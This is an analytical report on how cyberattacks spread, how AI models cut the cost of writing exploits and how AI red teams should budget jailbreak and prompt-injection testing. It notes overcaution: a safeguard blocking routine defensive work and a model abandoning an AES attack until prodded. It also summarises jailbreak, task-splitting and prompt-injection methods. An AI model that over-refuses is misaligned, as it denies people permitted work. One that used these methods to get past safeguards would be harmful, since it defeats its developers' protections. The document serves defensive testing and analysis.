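Many attacks that become common follow a similar route. Somebody publishes a technique, somebody else makes it work reliably on machines they do not control, and then a programmer packages it for people who could not have written it. The route does not have to start with a published paper. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, spread using a leaked exploit that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency.

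Making an attack reliable is often the hardest part. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured this step for language models made by Anthropic, an AI company. They gave the models recent security patches, which help an attacker because they show what the software's maker changed. They then counted how often a model could make the unpatched program crash, which shows that it had located the flaw, and how often it could take control:

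| Target | Model | Flaws tested | Crash | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |

Opus 4.8 found most of the flaws but could exploit hardly any of them. On Windows, it built some of the pieces of an exploit several times but failed to combine them.

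A criminal with a reliable exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Demand for new exploits can also run out. In Allodi and colleagues' model, a criminal with one working exploit for a program has little reason to buy another for the same version.

### Attacks that stayed in the laboratory

Criminals have hardly used Spectre, a well-known attack on processors. Processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next, and in January 2018 researchers revealed that wrong guesses leave traces from which one program can infer another's secrets. Academics have since published many variants, but public reports of criminals using any of them are very rare. The attacker must already be running code on the victim's machine, where ordinary malware can often steal saved passwords.

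Some attacks are too impractical to spread, even if criminals wanted to use them. Cryptographers have spent more than two decades attacking weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The standard version scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers commonly attack one with seven. One such attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. Cryptographers study these attacks to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

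Research on cars had a more immediate effect. In a post on SIGARCH's blog *Computer Architecture Today*, Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang describe papers from the early 2010s in which researchers used a car's internet-connected components to open its doors or control its brakes. The programming error was familiar, but the attack showed that manufacturers had made a serious design mistake by not separating the circuits that drive the car from those that connect to the internet. Sethumadhavan and Tang credit the research with security improvements in newer vehicles and mention no earlier criminal use of such an attack.

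An attack paper can also lead companies to adopt a known defence. In 2015 Sethumadhavan and other researchers showed that an attacker could use a web browser to spy on a computer through side channels, which are traces, such as timing, that a processor leaves as it works. Several major browsers then added defences based on an approach that a paper had suggested three years earlier.

### Needless research or successful defence

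If criminals do not use an attack, the research on it may have been needless, or the defences it led to may have worked. If they also ignore systems that lack those defences, there is probably another reason. Anderson's study of cash machines allowed this comparison, and he knew of few thefts that exploited weak encryption, even at banks that had not installed security modules.

Spectre seems to fit the same pattern. Intel decided in 2018 not to issue fixes for some of its older processors, and no wave of attacks on their owners followed. This suggests that criminals had little use for Spectre, though they may just not have bothered to write a tool for a small and shrinking group of old machines. An intelligence agency might have used it without anyone noticing.

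The comparison is less informative for cars. Few criminals can make money by disabling a stranger's brakes, so criminals would probably have ignored the older, badly designed cars too. The redesign protects against a rare attacker who wants to hurt people, and years without an incident are weak evidence about whether it was worth the cost.

If criminals never use an attack on a proposed encryption standard, that can mean the research succeeded. SIKE was a candidate in a NIST competition until researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. Criminals never had a chance to use that attack on a NIST standard, but if NIST had adopted SIKE without finding the flaw, almost anyone could have afforded to run the attack.

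### The price of an exploit

Machines now routinely discover attacks, although Sethumadhavan and Tang, in a blog post from about 2017, doubted that they had the creativity to do so and called most attacks "manual heroic efforts". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

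The model also reduced the need for expertise. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit.

Exploits for flaws that already have a patch are even cheaper. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. An expert who charged $100 an hour and needed four 40-hour weeks to write one would cost $16,000. The speed may matter more than the saving. Of 25 already-patched flaws that Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before Microsoft's automatic service had installed the patches on any of the computers it manages. For most computers, installation takes about a week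 or longer.

An intruder would still need a stolen password or some other way in before using any of the 21 Windows flaws, because each one lets somebody who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine.

The results show how quickly an estimate of difficulty can go out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and it used one rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine. A company that had delayed patches based on those ratings would have been open to that exploit.

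Defenders can buy the same searches. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard part of testing. Carlini and colleagues expect language models eventually to help defenders more than attackers, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". The outcome depends largely on how fast software makers can deliver fixes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

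### The attack on HAWK

Models can also find flaws in the mathematics behind cryptography. HAWK, designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found a much faster way to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees.

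The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which HAWK's security depends. The researcher mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to check results with. Two copies of the model worked on the decisive idea. One labelled it infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work.

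The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls it especially worrying that the attack extended well-known tools and required no fundamentally new mathematics. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks on chatbots had likewise worked by rewording known tricks.

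The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work falls from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and the attack code runs in a few hours. HAWK's designers provided that version as a challenge for researchers, not for real use. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its advantage over rival schemes. No product used HAWK, so the attack put nobody's data at risk.

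By the definition used here, the attack on HAWK is still sophisticated, because $100,000 of computation is a lot for most criminals. But most of that money was spent finding the attack, which ENISA's smartcard guidance scores separately from repeating it. Anybody can now repeat the attack on the smallest version of HAWK by running the published code. If a product had used keys that small, the first attacker would have paid $100,000 and later ones almost nothing.

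Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Anthropic spent a similar sum on an improved attack on seven-round AES. In early runs, the model stopped and reported that the cipher was too hard to attack, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. The model took a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. A criminal can usually skip that month, because trying an exploit on the target shows whether it works.

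### Cheaper deception

AI also reduces the effort that simple attacks take, mainly by doing the preparation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked language models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which helps them write phishing emails aimed at particular employees. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes AI agents that took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to collect large numbers of passwords. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found criminals using live deepfake video to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

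None of these reports gives the cost of a phishing email or a fake video. In dollars, the cost of writing an exploit has probably fallen further, because it was much higher to begin with. A bulk phishing email was already nearly free before AI.

A small saving can change criminals' behaviour more than a large one. Suppose one carefully researched email in 100 succeeds and each success brings in $500, so an email earns $5 on average. If researching the recipient costs $10 in labour, the criminal loses $5 per email and will not send any. If a model does the research for 50 cents, the criminal makes $4.50 per email and has a reason to send thousands. The saving is only $9.50 per email, compared with $14,000 for the invented Windows exploit, but a criminal who can already get in with a stolen password may have no use for the exploit.

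Herley described the criminal's need to pick out profitable victims in advance as one of the protections against attack. That protection weakens as the work on each victim gets cheaper, because the criminal can choose wrongly more often and still make a profit. People who were not worth a telephone call may then be worth an automated one.

### What criminals have done so far

The clearest case of rapid spread is ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to carry out most of an intrusion. Its developer said it was for authorised testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July 2026 and its first known criminal use to August. By comparison, about four years passed between the WEP paper and the TJX thefts. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but by then other people had copied and modified it, and a paid version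 existed. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

According to the FBI, people with very little expertise can use ARTEX, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The scale of another case is less certain. In its text of 13 November, the FBI says that a compromise at the software company ConnectWise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

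ARTEX makes old methods faster. The FBI's list of entry routes includes weak administrator passwords, leaked credentials and common website flaws. ARTEX also generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, and ordinary security software blocked some of its attempts to reach more important machines. Most of the criminals ran it with cheap Chinese models rather than the most capable ones, which fits the economic view of attackers.

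In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals would therefore have needed many stolen credentials to use it widely. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

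By November, Google had found a server on which AI agents compared patched and unpatched versions of web applications to look for the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit with no human involved. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that a note on the server called the system a "pilot". Google says the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" but their speed and scale have changed. Defenders must also deal with many AI-written exploits that do not work.

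Figures on software flaws suggest a real change in attackers' behaviour. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers exploiting serious flaws soon after disclosure, rather than to many more zero-days. However, Markovic reports 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. August could be an unusual month, especially if one group used several of those exploits.

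Faster discovery by defenders can add to this growth. In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. The disclosure let careful customers protect themselves but also helped attackers find the flaw.

Most flaws still go unused. By late September, official records listed more than 67,000 new flaws for 2026, so the 141 that attackers are known to have exploited amount to about 0.2%. That matches the much older figure cited by Allodi and colleagues, although the two studies counted differently. Finding flaws has become easier for everyone, but attackers seem to be about as selective as before.

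It is too early to say whether sophisticated attacks are displacing simple ones. Verizon's 2026 survey, in which exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords, covers breaches only up to October 2025, before any of the AI-run intrusions described here.

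## How a red team should divide its effort

A red team has to decide what to test before it knows whether sophisticated attacks will displace simple ones. It can start from the rule that an attacker chooses the path with the highest p × G − c, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and c is the cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI assistant can read customer records. An intruder who wants them could phone the help desk and ask for an employee's login, send the assistant a hand-written prompt, or run an optimised attack against it. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. The last column shows what happens if the optimised attack costs 10 instead of 60.

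| Path | Chance of success | Cost | Value if the gain is 100 | Value if the gain is 1,000 | Value if the gain is 100 and the optimised attack costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk call | 0.5 | 2 | 48 | 498 | 48 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.4 | 1 | 39 | 399 | 39 |
| Optimised attack | 0.9 | 60 | 30 | 840 | 80 |

With a gain of 100, the attacker phones the help desk. Blocking the optimised attack alone changes nothing. Blocking the help desk lowers the attacker's best return from 48 to 39, blocking the hand-written prompt as well lowers it to 30, and blocking all three paths lowers it to zero. A team with time for only one path should therefore start with the help desk, but most of the benefit of blocking all three comes from blocking the last one.

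With a gain of 1,000, the optimised attack takes priority. Closing it off lowers the attacker's best return from 840 to 498, while work on the help desk alone does not lower it. In this example, the optimised attack takes priority over the telephone call once the gain exceeds 145 or, if the gain stays at 100, once the optimised attack's cost falls below 42.

The right order therefore depends on the stakes and on current costs, so a team has to work it out again when either changes. A team that last did so before language models could write a Windows exploit for about $2,000 may now have the wrong order.

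Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, and its ratings also depend on current conditions. The scale scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it.

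### What the calculation leaves out

The rule can rank only the paths that somebody has listed. If the company also has a forgotten server with a default password, worth 60 to the attacker, fixing the help desk achieves nothing. The red team has to spend some of its budget looking for unlisted paths, even though nobody can predict what the search will be worth.

Attackers also differ in how much they stand to gain. Suppose 90 of them would gain 100 each and ten would gain 1,000 each. Closing off the help desk reduces the gain of each attacker in the first group by 9, or 810 in total, and does not affect the second group. Closing off the optimised attack reduces the gain of each attacker in the second group by 342, or 3,420 in total, although nine attackers in ten would never have used it. These totals are only a rough guide for the company, whose losses may be much larger than the attackers'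 profits.

The calculation also assumes that the company can fix what the team finds. A help desk can start checking who is calling, but a developer who blocks one prompt may leave hundreds of rewordings that still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model that reads untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information it has been given. The remedy may be to limit what the assistant can read or do. Once the team has shown that such a limit is necessary, finding fifty more working prompts adds little.

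### Microsoft's experience

Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They recommend starting from the harm a failure could cause and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A model that summarises patients' records deserves more attention than the same model in a creative-writing tool. The team also considers what each model can do. Small models often cannot read encodings such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so testing them with encoded instructions would probably waste time.

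The paper advises teams to try simple techniques first and to attack whole systems. In its simplest case, the model often complied with harmful requests when testers wrote them inside an image. In another operation, the team combined hand-written prompt injections with a system's ability to run code and extracted private user data. A third case needed no AI technique, because a video-processing service used an outdated component with a well-known kind of flaw that could let an uploaded file reach the company's internal resources. BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the summary of a talk about the team's work, also says that prompt injection gets the attention but traditional security failures are "still top billing".

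The team automates part of its work because it has too many products to test entirely by hand. It developed PyRIT, a free program that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. In one example from BlueHat India, PyRIT saved close to 160 hours of manual probing, but its scorer frequently broke in tests for harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring adequate for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech. They relied on specialists for some other judgements and consider automatic scoring less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A team that automates its attacks may therefore need more expert hours to check the results.

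Some of the Microsoft team's tests involve no attacker, such as those of how chatbots respond to people in distress and whether an image generator depicts bosses as men and secretaries as women. The attacker's choice rule gives no weight to problems that arise without an attacker, so a company that cares about them has to budget for them separately.

All of this comes from one company's experience, without a controlled comparison. The paper gives no figures for how many hours each method took or how many flaws each found. Its claim that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones rests on examples, including the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, rather than on success rates of its own. A team that tries simple attacks first will also tend to find most of its flaws that way, even if other methods would have found just as many.

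In the paper, the aim of repeated testing and repair is to make an attack cost more than it would earn. In the worked example, a hand-written prompt costs 1 and earns 40 on average, so the company would have to make it forty times as expensive or cut its chance of success from 40% to 1%. Anthropic has a similar aim for its own safeguards. It does not expect to prevent every jailbreak, but wants the rest to be slow and costly enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

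### How developers divided testing in 2026

In 2026 leading AI developers used a mixture of paid experts, bounties and automated search. Much of this work looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to help with most or all forbidden tasks of a certain kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a language model released that June, describes how different groups tested its safeguards against hacking:

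| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of a set of short tasks |
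| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | Jailbreaks for several tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | About 20 hours | None |

The institute's experts achieved more in a few days than the public did in 1,000 hours, but the two groups faced different tests. Bounty participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In the public bounty, they attacked an older model with similar safeguards. They also had to complete whole tasks, while the institute's first success was on single questions.

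The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. Prizes are a poor way to pay for work that usually fails. For example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biology safety test, according to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026). A specialist who expected a 2% chance of winning from 50 hours of work would earn an average of $10 an hour.

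OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a common AI chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in a later model, GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, enough to hire a $100-an-hour specialist for 10,000 hours. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks reported before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The automated search may still have been worthwhile, since it could have helped OpenAI remove other jailbreaks that the institute would have found even sooner.

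The institute's own work combines people and programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, when a model refused, testers sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied. The team also got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours.

Giving every product the same number of hours would be a poor way to divide a red team's effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that UK AISI needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes for some other harmful content. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A one-hour test would have been more than long enough to break the weaker safeguards but might have found no flaws in the stronger ones.

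### A small bypass with large consequences

Fable 5's safeguards failed in a way its testers had not concentrated on. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards by prompting, and it applied export controls to the model three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. It restored access on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

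The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It describes the work as routine defence that the safeguards blocked only out of caution. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new and would score at or near zero on Anthropic's severity scale.

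Most of the testing before the launch had used offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. That was a sensible priority for stopping attackers, but it gave too little weight to how much a minor bypass could harm the company. A bypass that earns an attacker little can still hurt the developer if customers or governments react badly to it.

The repair was a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A red team that counts only the flaws it helps to close will miss such side effects.

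### What an expert adds to random search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random search with expert guidance on the same models. Working for FAR.AI, they collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

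| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, and they did well in nearly every area where random attacks did. A team that only wants to learn whether a model is easy to break may not need the expert, since $58 would buy only about 35 minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour.

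Timm and colleagues saved money by trying each attack on a small sample first and fully testing only the few that did well. Running all 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million tests. If each request cost 10 cents, testing one attack on all 360 would cost $36, and screening it on 20 would cost $2. Fully testing 1,000 attacks would then cost $36,000. Screening them all and fully testing the best 100 would cost $5,600, but might discard a few good attacks that did poorly in the screen by chance.

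They left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because these cost much more to run. Such attacks can, however, be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that these models resisted a large sample of ready-made attacks. The UK institute had already found jailbreaks for both families of safeguards, though the developers changed their defences before this test.

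### What each side would fund

A red team persuaded by Apruzzese and colleagues would put most of its effort into paths that intruders already use. It would test the help desk, accounts, filters and ordinary code around the model, and try hand-written prompts before anything that needs heavy computation. It would attempt an optimised attack only after identifying an attacker with the necessary access and enough to gain.

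Someone persuaded by Carlini, Tramèr or Nasr would hire specialists, tell them exactly how the defence works, and give them enough time and computing power to design an attack for it. A list of old jailbreaks would serve as a first check. The specialists might well use a simple attack in the end, as Tramèr and colleagues often did, but they would not stop just because the first few simple ones failed.

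The first budget suits a company that wants to know how its product will fare against the attackers it is likely to meet this year, and the second suits one that wants to know whether a particular defence works as claimed. Testing the defence matters most when the company plans to rely on it, for example by giving an AI agent access to bank accounts because a new filter is supposed to stop prompt injection.

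Most companies need some of both, and the work overlaps. An expert who studies how the whole system fits together may find both the forgotten server and the weakness in the filter. Neither side has much reason to pay for a computed attack on a copy of the model if the copy lacks the product's filters and nobody has made a claim about the model alone.

### Reserving effort for rare attackers

A team that always tests simple attacks first may never get to anything else, because new products keep arriving with simple flaws. The team can then go years without testing defences against a rare attacker with a large budget. Incident records will not show this gap until such an attacker strikes, and may not show it even then if the attacker is stealthy.

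The team can avoid this by reserving some of its hours for imitating well-funded attackers before it starts counting findings, and by setting that share according to the stakes, for example in proportion to expected losses. Suppose simple attacks cost a company $2 million a year, and a sophisticated attack has a 1% chance each year of costing it $100 million. The expected loss from the sophisticated attack is $1 million a year, so it gets a third of the hours.

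That share depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure well. The same method gives sophisticated attacks about 5% of the hours if the chance is 0.1% a year, and 60% if the chance is 3%. The company still has to choose a probability, but writing it down lets other people challenge it. A small shop that could lose at most $50,000 has little reason to reserve any hours for sophisticated attacks, and would do better to install updates promptly.

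Expected losses also don't measure how much the testing would help. If another 100 hours on simple attacks would prevent $50,000 of losses and the same hours on sophisticated attacks would prevent $80,000, the team should move hours to the sophisticated attacks, whatever the original shares were. If nobody could fix the flaws the extra testing found, the company might do better to spend the money limiting the damage.

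The red team should spend its reserve on the methods a well-funded attacker would use, which don't have to involve gradients. Against a chatbot, it might pay for several weeks of an expert's time and an automated search for attack prompts written in ordinary sentences. Against a file scanner whose model is public, a gradient-based attack would be a better use of the money.

A red team can save some time by automating its tests for known attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, describes regression tests that check whether the model still resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A program can repeat these tests after every change while people look for new kinds of attack.

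### What a report should record

A report that a red team "found no universal jailbreak" means little unless it also states how much effort the team spent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding one. It reports that 10a Labs used more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, but gives no hours, so readers cannot compare how much work the two contractors did.

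The same document describes the 11 cases that Trajectory Labs reported as possible breaks. One was work that Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of these ten produced a working exploit, always with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models to manage as much on their own. Readers who doubt that can see what the claim rests on because the document describes the cases instead of giving only the number of universal jailbreaks.

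The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. For one set of tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Some of OpenAI's tests also used attacking programs that had played no part in training the model, which guards against the model scoring well because it is familiar with the attacker.

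Attacks may still succeed in future even if every attempt so far has failed. All 2,000 submissions to the private bounty for Fable 5 failed. If they had been independent and equally likely to work, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, 10,000 more submissions would produce about 15 jailbreaks. Real submissions vary in quality, so a single expert might do much better than this, and a crowd of beginners much worse.

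Reports should also state which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, and whether the testers could see the model's internals or run their own programs. The UK institute warned that its times for Fable 5, such as "a few hours", did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with other models', because its staff had to adapt their methods to unfamiliar tasks.

Reports most easily leave out the paths that nobody tried. The professionals and AI agents who searched the university network in Lin and colleagues' study were not allowed to deceive staff, and FAR.AI did not run attacks that adapt to their target. Both limits are reasonable, and both papers disclose them. A company could do the same with a short table, such as this invented one for the AI assistant in the worked example:

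| Path | Person-hours | Attempts | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 60 | 900 | Same as a customer | Three jailbreaks, two fixed |
| Optimised attack | 40, plus $2,000 of computing | 50,000 | Full access to the model, filters off | One jailbreak, which the filters block |
| Code around the assistant | 100 | Not counted | Source code | Four flaws, all fixed |
| Help-desk calls | 0 | 0 | None | Not tried, because the contractor that runs the help desk refused |

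The fourth row shows that nobody has checked whether a caller can still get an employee's login, and that the company needs to persuade its contractor to allow the test. A manager who read only the first three rows might think the customer records were fairly safe.
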